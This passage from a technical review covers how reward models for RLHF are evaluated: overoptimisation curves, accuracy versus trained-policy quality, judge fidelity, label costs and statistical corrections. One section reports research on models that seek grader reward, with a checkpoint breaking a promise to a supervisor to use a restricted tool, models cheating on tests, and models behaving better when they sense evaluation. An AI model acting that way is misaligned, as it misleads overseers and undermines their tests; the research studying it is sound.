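| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| VPL, a personalised reward model | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL, a personalised reward model | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personal preferences. It is more surprising that most of them beat chance, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't be expected to predict purely personal wishes. Differences in the general quality of the responses probably helped the models. Human annotators rated the preferred responses 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones only 1.44 to 1.49, but they also rated the preferred responses 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.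 A reward model could therefore choose correctly in many cases without knowing anything about the user.

The personalised models were also at a disadvantage, because some of them need several examples from each user and the dataset has only one question per user. The team had to adapt these models. The labels show which response met a written list of wishes. Users did not choose between the responses themselves, so a user might have preferred the other response.

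Whether one score should represent people who disagree depends partly on why they disagree. A single score makes sense if people mostly share a view and some labels are careless. *RE-PO* takes this approach, estimating each annotator's reliability and giving less weight to those with low estimates. Training on MultiPref with these weights raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3% to 44.4%. But a language model judges that benchmark, so the improvement doesn't show whether the annotators with low weights were careless or had consistent minority tastes.

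Another argument for using one score is practical. A developer who trains a single policy has to settle conflicts between people's judgements somehow, and a score at least makes the compromise explicit. On questions such as harmlessness, where people usually agree, the compromise may lose little.

A single average score can hide real disagreement between people. If half of users rate a response 0 and the rest rate it 4, it has the same average as a response everyone rates 2. Wang, He and colleagues found both low and high helpfulness ratings for 24.3% of the responses they examined in HelpSteer2. Their diffusion model can represent such a split by producing two clusters of scores. It did so for 63.2% of the responses with polarised ratings, but also for 37.6% of those on which people nearly agreed, so two clusters are only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

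Asking the same people again can help to distinguish real differences in taste from careless answers. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A reward model that always favours short answers matches 70% of all votes, and no single ranking can do better. Its accuracy is 100% for the first group and zero for the second. A personalised model could serve the minority better if they give the same answers a week later, but not if their answers change at random. Developers who keep one score for everyone can still report its accuracy for each group. They can also leave a whole group out of training to test how well the score represents people whose judgements it wasn't trained on.

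## Training a policy against the reward model

Held-out judgements show how well a reward model predicts people's choices, but most developers want to use it to train a good policy. To test whether better predictions lead to better policies, some researchers score several reward models on a measure such as pairwise accuracy, train a policy with each, and check whether the models with better scores produced better policies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a high correlation between scores and policy quality as one sign of a good benchmark.

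### The curve of proxy reward against true reward

Finding the point where training starts to do harm takes many measurements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using the gold model to score the policy's responses during optimisation.

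The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 responses. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

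Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so a developer could optimise against them for longer. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate that dividing the training into $k$ rounds, and collecting new labels for a new reward model in each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same.

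In this experiment, proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs reached similar gold scores in best-of-1,000 sampling, whether that loss came from model size or more data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence that the loss predicts how much optimisation a reward model can withstand.

However, these curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want, because the gold model stands in for people and the proxies shared its architecture and learned only from its labels. A single curve can also hide a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on learned visual rewards, describes policies whose success at the task rose while one kind of failure became more common. A plot of the success rate alone would have shown steady improvement.

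### Equal accuracy and unequal results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the gold-model design to test accuracy itself. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

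$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and the other two are policies trained on the proxy and on the gold model itself. If training on the gold model raises the score by 2 and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy delivers 60% of the possible gain.

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced very different shares. The design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the share, since the ten reward models differed only in how many labels the team had reversed, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in their biases.

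Wen and colleagues compare these results with the simple theory of lucky errors, in which quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed. A reward model's accuracy $a$ on random pairs then determines what share of any gain in score is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it also has an exact form:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

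Half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths of it is real at 90%. If the theory held, reward models with equal accuracy would overoptimise equally, and the gold score would never fall. The gold score hardly fell when one reward model served as the gold standard, but when another did, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Errors must therefore grow in some regions that the policy reaches, and average accuracy doesn't show which regions.

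The team also looked for test sets that would predict the results better.

- **Whose responses to use.** Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.
- **Which responses to compare.** For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy further towards high scores.
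- **Which subjects to test.** In best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics predicted the results on mathematics far better than accuracy on any other subject did. In PPO, where one policy learns from all the prompts together, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those results.
- **How many responses per prompt.** Five responses per prompt predicted the results slightly better than two. With a fixed budget for annotation, the advantage remained for best-of-n but mostly disappeared for PPO.

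Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Gehrmann suspects that neglected calibration is one reason benchmark scores and training results diverge, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration checks on the finished system. Such checks can still be useful despite the low correlations. But rescaling the scores changes calibration without changing rankings, so calibration matters mainly to developers who act on the size of a score difference.

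### Human votes on nine trained policies

A gold reward model can't show whether people like the resulting policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore tested trained policies with users. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), covers 12 domains with 12 metrics. Seven domains and seven metrics use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). The other five domains and five metrics use questions with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same language model.

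To find out which metrics mattered, the team chose nine reward models that did well on the original RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring response, labelled as preferred, with a random lower-ranked response, labelled as rejected. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models over six days in September 2024.

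The starting model had an Arena score of 1178. Five trained policies scored 11 to 38 points higher, and the other four scored 2 to 6 points lower, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points. A lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of comparisons. The lowest-scoring policy was trained against the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Counting only a reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80. Frick and colleagues attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any weak domain. How well a reward model ranked 20 whole language models had almost no correlation with the outcome. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in such a ranking, but the policy learns from the individual judgements. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated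 negatively with the votes.

These results were obtained under conditions that favour accuracy. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes came from one website. The team also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and domain on only nine policies, so the best correlations are probably somewhat too high. Each reward model scored only responses that the starting policy had already written, and DPO then trained the policy on fixed pairs of those responses, so the policy had no opportunity to search for new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model.

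### RewardBench 2 and the policy's own lineage

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-n sampling and PPO. In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with no preference training. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The factuality domain was the best predictor, and the mathematics domain predicted results on both mathematics and programming. The high correlation makes sense because RewardBench 2 sets a similar task, picking the best of four responses.

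For the second test, the team used PPO to train the same Tulu model against each of 17 reward models, then averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1. The weakest reward models on the benchmark produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 average that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

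Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies. When Malik and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama's instruction-tuned model instead of a Tulu model, the trained policy was much worse, although both lines descend from the same Llama base model. A reward model whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also produced a worse policy. Using a different starting model did more damage, which persisted when the team changed the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

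The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters. One possible reason is that a reward model scores responses more reliably when they resemble text its own base model would generate. The theorem about reward variance also implies that the best reward model depends on the policy. But the rule may not extend to other kinds of training. In Frick's DPO experiment, a reward model built on InternLM2 7B improved the Llama policy by 26 points, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B left it unchanged.

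The PPO results may also overstate how well ordinary training would do, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak, but a developer without a reliable measure of quality might not know when to stop training.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collapse of that kind. The team compared two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.2% on PPE's human votes, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The policy wrote a response, the reward model compared it with a reference answer from another language model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than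 the reference also received −1.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the reasons the two judges gave. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points is right for the wrong reason, and a policy that learns from this judge may produce more bullet points and no more sympathy. The team calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. The "fidelity score" is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

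$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

They then trained new judges. The ordinary method rewards a judge for every correct verdict, whereas R-Align rewards it only if the verdict is correct and another language model rates its reasons as matching the reference. The table gives each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the average score across eight benchmarks of the policy trained with it. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

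| Reward model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
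| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | about 54.8 |

Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that were spurious. R-Align improved both figures, and the policies trained against its judges performed best at each size. At 14 billion parameters, about two thirds of that policy's lead over the one trained against the verdict-only judge came from three conversation benchmarks that language models grade.

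Across the reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's average, while the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. The other two test sets showed a similar contrast. With only seven policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity. These intervals are probably too narrow, because six of the seven reward models come from two base models. The last figure in the table is inferred, as the value that reproduces the published correlations.

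Most of the gap between the two correlations also depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81 for accuracy and falls to 0.90 for fidelity. The other six judges are Qwen3 models, like the policy, while RRM-32B comes from another team, so a mismatch of the kind Malik and colleagues found could explain some of its failure. The experiment shows that outcomes can differ greatly between equally accurate judges, but it doesn't establish that fidelity generally predicts those outcomes much better than accuracy does.

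The reference reasons also need scrutiny, because a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote them. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human annotators. For the other two datasets, it was told only which response was supposed to be better and had to explain why, so it would have justified mistaken labels too. Gemini 3 Pro then assessed whether each judge's reasons matched the reference reasons. Its own rate of spurious correctness was the lowest of the 20 models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is expected, since it wrote the reference reasons.

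On 53 HelpSteer3 examples, its decisions about matches with the reference agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect). That check did not test whether the reference gave the right reasons. A judge's written reasons may also differ from whatever determined its verdict. A stronger test would use references written by people and add judges from several model families that differ in fidelity but not in accuracy.

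### When accuracy predicts the result

The studies seem to disagree about accuracy, but they tested different uses.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with the result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 | none, as the 90 combinations overlap |
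| Frick and colleagues | DPO on fixed responses | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.64 | none, as the 90 combinations overlap |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | little effect above a benchmark score of about 50 | – |
| Lai and colleagues | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |

The case for measuring accuracy is strong when the reward model only chooses among responses written by an unchanged policy, because the test then closely resembles the use. Even so, accuracy on random pairs can miss rare responses that the reward model picks whenever they appear, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100. The largest experiment in the table chose among only 16 responses.

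PPO weakens the link between a reward model's test accuracy and the trained policy's performance, because the policy moves towards whatever earns a high score, including responses unlike those in the test. Accuracy is still useful for ruling out poor reward models, which also did worse in Malik's PPO runs. Among good reward models, the choice depends more on lineage, training prompts and the spread of scores on the policy's own responses than on accuracy.

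Part of the disagreement is statistical. A measure that separates good reward models from bad ones will have a lower correlation if researchers test only good ones. If the original correlation is $r$ and the new group has a fraction $u$ of the original spread in accuracy, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If $r=0.87$, cutting the spread in accuracy to a quarter lowers the correlation to $r'=0.40$. Lai's seven reward models all scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, so a correlation of 0.37 would not be surprising even if accuracy were a good predictor over a wider range. Conversely, a wider spread can raise the correlation, as may have happened with MRMBench's high correlations.

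The original RewardBench had a negative correlation in Frick's experiment, which a narrow range can't explain by itself. With nine policies, the result could be due to chance. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark, which was well known. Malik and colleagues found a sign of such tuning when they compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

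A lead of a few points in accuracy is a weak reason to choose one strong reward model over another for PPO. A developer would get much better evidence from a short training run with each, with the resulting policies scored by people who did not help label the training data.

### Policies that reason about their grader

All these experiments assume that a policy finds a reward model's flaws by trial and error. In 2022 Gao and colleagues noted that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that were. More recent models sometimes reason explicitly about what their grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) will reward.

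*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far this affects behaviour. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

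1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

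Suppose the first copy uses a style 80% of the time when told that the grader prefers it, and the second uses it 30% of the time when told that users prefer it. The 50-point gap in the grader's favour measures reward-seeking. The two preferences should conflict, because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

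Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then find that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it broke the promise much less often once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

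The method also gave sensible results where the team knew what to expect. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which authority each of three models had been trained to please. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on tests, its gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less.

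OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, and the results cover mainly programming. The documents also described graders that check code, whereas a reward model predicts human preferences. However, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned false facts about what reward models prefer and then behaved in line with those supposed preferences, so the concern extends beyond programming.

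Tests of a reward model before training use responses from a policy that has no particular tendency to exploit the reward model's errors. If 1 in 10,000 of those responses exploits a flaw, a policy that learns what the reward model scores highly could produce such responses routinely, so the flaw's frequency in the test would be a poor guide to its frequency later. Reward-seeking does no harm where the reward model is right, because the policy then does what people want, but it makes each remaining error more harmful.

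In evaluations after training, a policy may also treat a benchmark or a language-model judge as one more grader and behave well because it expects a score. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The trained policy's performance could then look better than it would in ordinary use, and every experiment in this section uses that performance as the standard for judging other measures.

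Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking at several points during training. A developer could adapt their method by teaching one copy of the policy that the reward model favours long answers while users want short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy then writes longer answers than the second, tests on the starting policy's responses are a poor guide to how the reward model will handle the responses it scores later in training.

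## What each measure costs and which are practical at scale

A developer can repeat a check throughout training only if it is cheap. The computing each check needs is easiest to compare in scoring passes, each of which runs the reward model on one prompt and response. Training on a response takes about three times the arithmetic of scoring it. Human labels usually cost more than computing, but because they describe pairs of responses rather than a particular reward model, one labelled set can test every checkpoint (a version saved during training) until the policy's responses change too much.

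In the table, a design is a combination of base model, preference data and training method. "No" in the weights column means the measure needs only the reward model's scores.

| Measure | Scoring passes | Human labels | Extra training | Weights | What it reveals | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swaps and cycles (generative judges) | 2 per pair, 3 per triple | None | None | No | Contradictory verdicts | Every checkpoint |
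| Correlations between quality scores | 1 per response | Ratings of each quality, reusable | None | No | Qualities the model has merged | Every release |
| Rewording | 2 per reworded pair | A sample of checks, reusable | None | No | Sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter | Every checkpoint |
| Search for wrongly scored inputs | Thousands or more per prompt | Checks on what it finds | None | For gradient searches | Severe errors, but not how common they are | Every release |
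| Distance from familiar responses | 1 per response | None | One compressed reward model | Yes | A policy's drift towards unfamiliar responses | Every policy checkpoint |
| Bias directions and sparse features | 1 per response | Examples of the bias | An autoencoder, for features | Yes | How a known bias enters the score | Once per design |
| Retraining with new seeds and data | 1 per response per model | None | 5 to 10 reward models | Base model's | Scores that depend on chance | Once per design |
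| Retraining on other base models | 1 per response per model | None | 1 reward model per base model | Base models' | Preferences inherited from the base model | Once per design |
| Held-out human judgements | 2 per pair | 1,000 or more, reusable | None | No | Agreement with people | Every checkpoint, with new labels for each release |
| Best-of-n test | *n* per prompt | Several hundred | None | No | Errors that selection brings out | Every release |
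| Training a policy | 1 per response generated | Several hundred | 1 policy or more | Policy's | Effects of optimisation | Once per design |

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a fixed set of labels will tend to overestimate its accuracy, so some labels should stay unused until the release.

### Ensembles that share a network

Two kinds of ensemble avoid training and storing several complete reward models. A last-layer ensemble, like the one Banerjee and colleagues used, has several output layers on one shared network. In an adapter ensemble, each member also has a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to the shared network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare their sizes. For $k$ members, with $M$ parameters in the network, $L$ in an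 output layer and $A$ in an adapter, the totals are

$$k(M+L),\qquad M+kL,\qquad M+kL+kA$$

for separate models, a last-layer ensemble and an adapter ensemble. Five separate models with 8 billion parameters each take up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Either kind of shared ensemble takes up about 16, assuming 20 million parameters per adapter. Zhang and colleagues couldn't use separate models in PPO at all, because they would have had to load several reward models at once.

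Adapters save memory more than training time. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a study of image classifiers, an ensemble of 16 adapters used a ninth of the memory of 16 separate networks and predicted over five times faster, but took about as long to train.

In best-of-n sampling, the adapter ensemble did as well as separate models. This shows that the ensemble's average score is useful, but it doesn't show that its members disagree as much as fully retrained models would. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone worked poorly, so they first trained the whole shared network on one set of preferences. Every member therefore inherits whatever the network learned at that stage.

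*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary adapter ensembles estimate uncertainty badly, probably because their members are too similar. It adds a training term that makes the adapters differ more. This may help a developer penalise uncertain rewards, but disagreement between the adapters then depends partly on the strength of that term, so the flip rate no longer estimates the effect of retraining.

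Neither kind of shared ensemble can measure variation from the base model. In Eisenstein's experiments, changing the base model altered best-of-n picks more than changing the fine-tuning seed did. A developer can estimate how much disagreement a shared ensemble misses by training a few complete reward models on different base models, once per design. If those models disagree on 12% of pairs and the adapters on 4%, for example, the adapter ensemble shows only a third of the disagreement. It can still show whether disagreement grows during policy training.

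### Language-model judges in place of people

The 100,000 GPT-4 judgements for *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Human judgements cost far more, but a model judge is a poor substitute for people if it makes the same mistakes as the reward model.

Language model judges share mistakes. Gehrmann had language models decide whether summaries were supported by their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. No language model matched more than 74% of the human labels. If these two models each matched about 72%, then about 80% of each model's errors were shared with the other, though some of these apparent errors may be due to doubtful human labels.

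Adding judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine were worth 2.0. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all the sentence datasets, within the margin of error. A developer should therefore pay for one good judge and spend the rest on human labels.

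Another way to save money is to use a cheap judge for easy cases and send only its low-confidence cases to an expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found only small gains from this. The language-model judges repeated nearly all of one cheaper model's confident errors, even at high effort.

A judge's bias also depends on what it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. A correction worked out for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

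### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels. Suppose a developer wants to know a reward model's accuracy. For each pair, let $Y=1$ if the reward model agrees with the human label and $f=1$ if it agrees with the judge, and 0 otherwise. People label $n$ random pairs. The judge labels those and $N$ more. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

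$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n+\lambda\big(\bar f_N-\bar f_n\big)$$

where each bar is an average over the $n$ or $N$ pairs. The first term is the ordinary accuracy on human labels. The second corrects for an unusually easy or hard human-labelled sample, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction.

For example, a reward model might agree with people on 75% of the human-labelled pairs, and with the judge on 78% of those pairs and 80% of the others. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is 76%. The judge's labels alone would give about 80%. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the others.

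With the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $f$. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the judge saves a share $\rho^2$ of the human labels, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number needed.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on comparisons between translation systems. With one language-model judge, 95% confidence intervals based only on machine scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone. But with few human labels, the standard test can report a difference too often, because it estimates $\lambda$ and the variance from the same small sample.

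Machine labels may reduce the number of human labels needed by much less when the data are preference pairs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. The table shows the share of human labels that would no longer be needed to test a reward model with 75% accuracy if a judge could supply unlimited machine labels. That share depends on how often the judge agrees with people and how often it makes the same errors as the reward model.

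| Judge agrees with people | Saving if errors are independent | Saving if judge and reward model agree on 75% of pairs | Saving if they agree on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 90% | 57% | 54% | 53% |

A judge that matches people 68% of the time saves almost no human labels, and shared errors eliminate even that small saving. The simplest version of the method, which sets $\lambda=1$, can even increase the number of labels needed. If the judge's errors are independent, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that this version would need 57% more human labels than ignoring the judge. The best value of $\lambda$ in that case is about 0.28.

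Better judges will help only up to a point, because people often disagree about which response they prefer. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) also prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

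### Labelling the pairs on which reward models disagree

When two reward models prefer the same response, a human label can't show which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the pairs on which models disagree most.

1. They sampled 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.
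2. Ten reward models scored every response, and the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each of the 45 combinations of two reward models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' score differences were furthest apart.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each of these 450 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking of the reward models.

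The competition used 450 comparisons, 95.5% fewer than the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of responses. A random sample of 450 pairs would save just as many, so it is fairer to compare how stable the two rankings are. Over five runs of the competition with new prompts and language models, most reward models kept the same or a neighbouring rank. Rankings from random samples of the same size varied much more. Selecting only five pairs per combination gave nearly the same ranking as selecting 100.

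Three researchers also judged 200 of the selected pairs, and their majority vote matched Claude's verdict on 94.5% of them. This strongly supports using Claude as a judge on these pairs, though three researchers may not represent a model's users.

The competition's results can't be used to estimate ordinary accuracy. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so their average agreement with the judge is 50% however good they are. The ten models' agreement rates ranged from 24.9% to 91.6% and averaged 49.9%. The competition also excludes pairs that both models get wrong.

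Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, although it scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate its robustness. The rescaling may also have affected the ranking, because a few extreme scores can squeeze the rest of a model's scores together. The largest gaps then occur mostly where the other model is confident, and confident preferences are more often right.

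A developer can keep most of the saving and still get an unbiased comparison by choosing disagreements at random instead of taking the most extreme ones. If two reward models disagree on a share $d$ of all pairs, and model A is right in a share $w$ of those disagreements, then

$$\text{accuracy}_A-\text{accuracy}_B=d\,(2w-1)$$

Scoring the pairs with both models gives $d$, the share of pairs on which they disagree, so we need human labels only to estimate $w$, the share of those disagreements in which model A is right. If the models disagree on 15% of pairs and A is right in 58% of 400 randomly chosen disagreements, A is 2.4 percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Getting the same margin from pairs chosen at random from the full set would take about 2,700 labels.

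### An evaluation plan for an 8-billion-parameter reward model

Suppose a developer has trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 100,000 preference pairs and wants to know whether it should replace the previous one. The test uses 3,000 new prompts from the intended use. Each prompt has 16 responses from the policy and one random pair of responses.

- **Accuracy:** People label 1,500 of the random pairs. Two more people label 200 of these, to measure how often annotators agree.
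- **Comparison with the previous model:** If the two models disagree on 15% of the 3,000 pairs, that makes 450 disagreements. People have already labelled about half and now label the other 225.
- **Rewording:** The developer paraphrases each pair, adds typing errors and changes the formatting. For each kind of change, people check 100 pairs to see whether the better response is still better.
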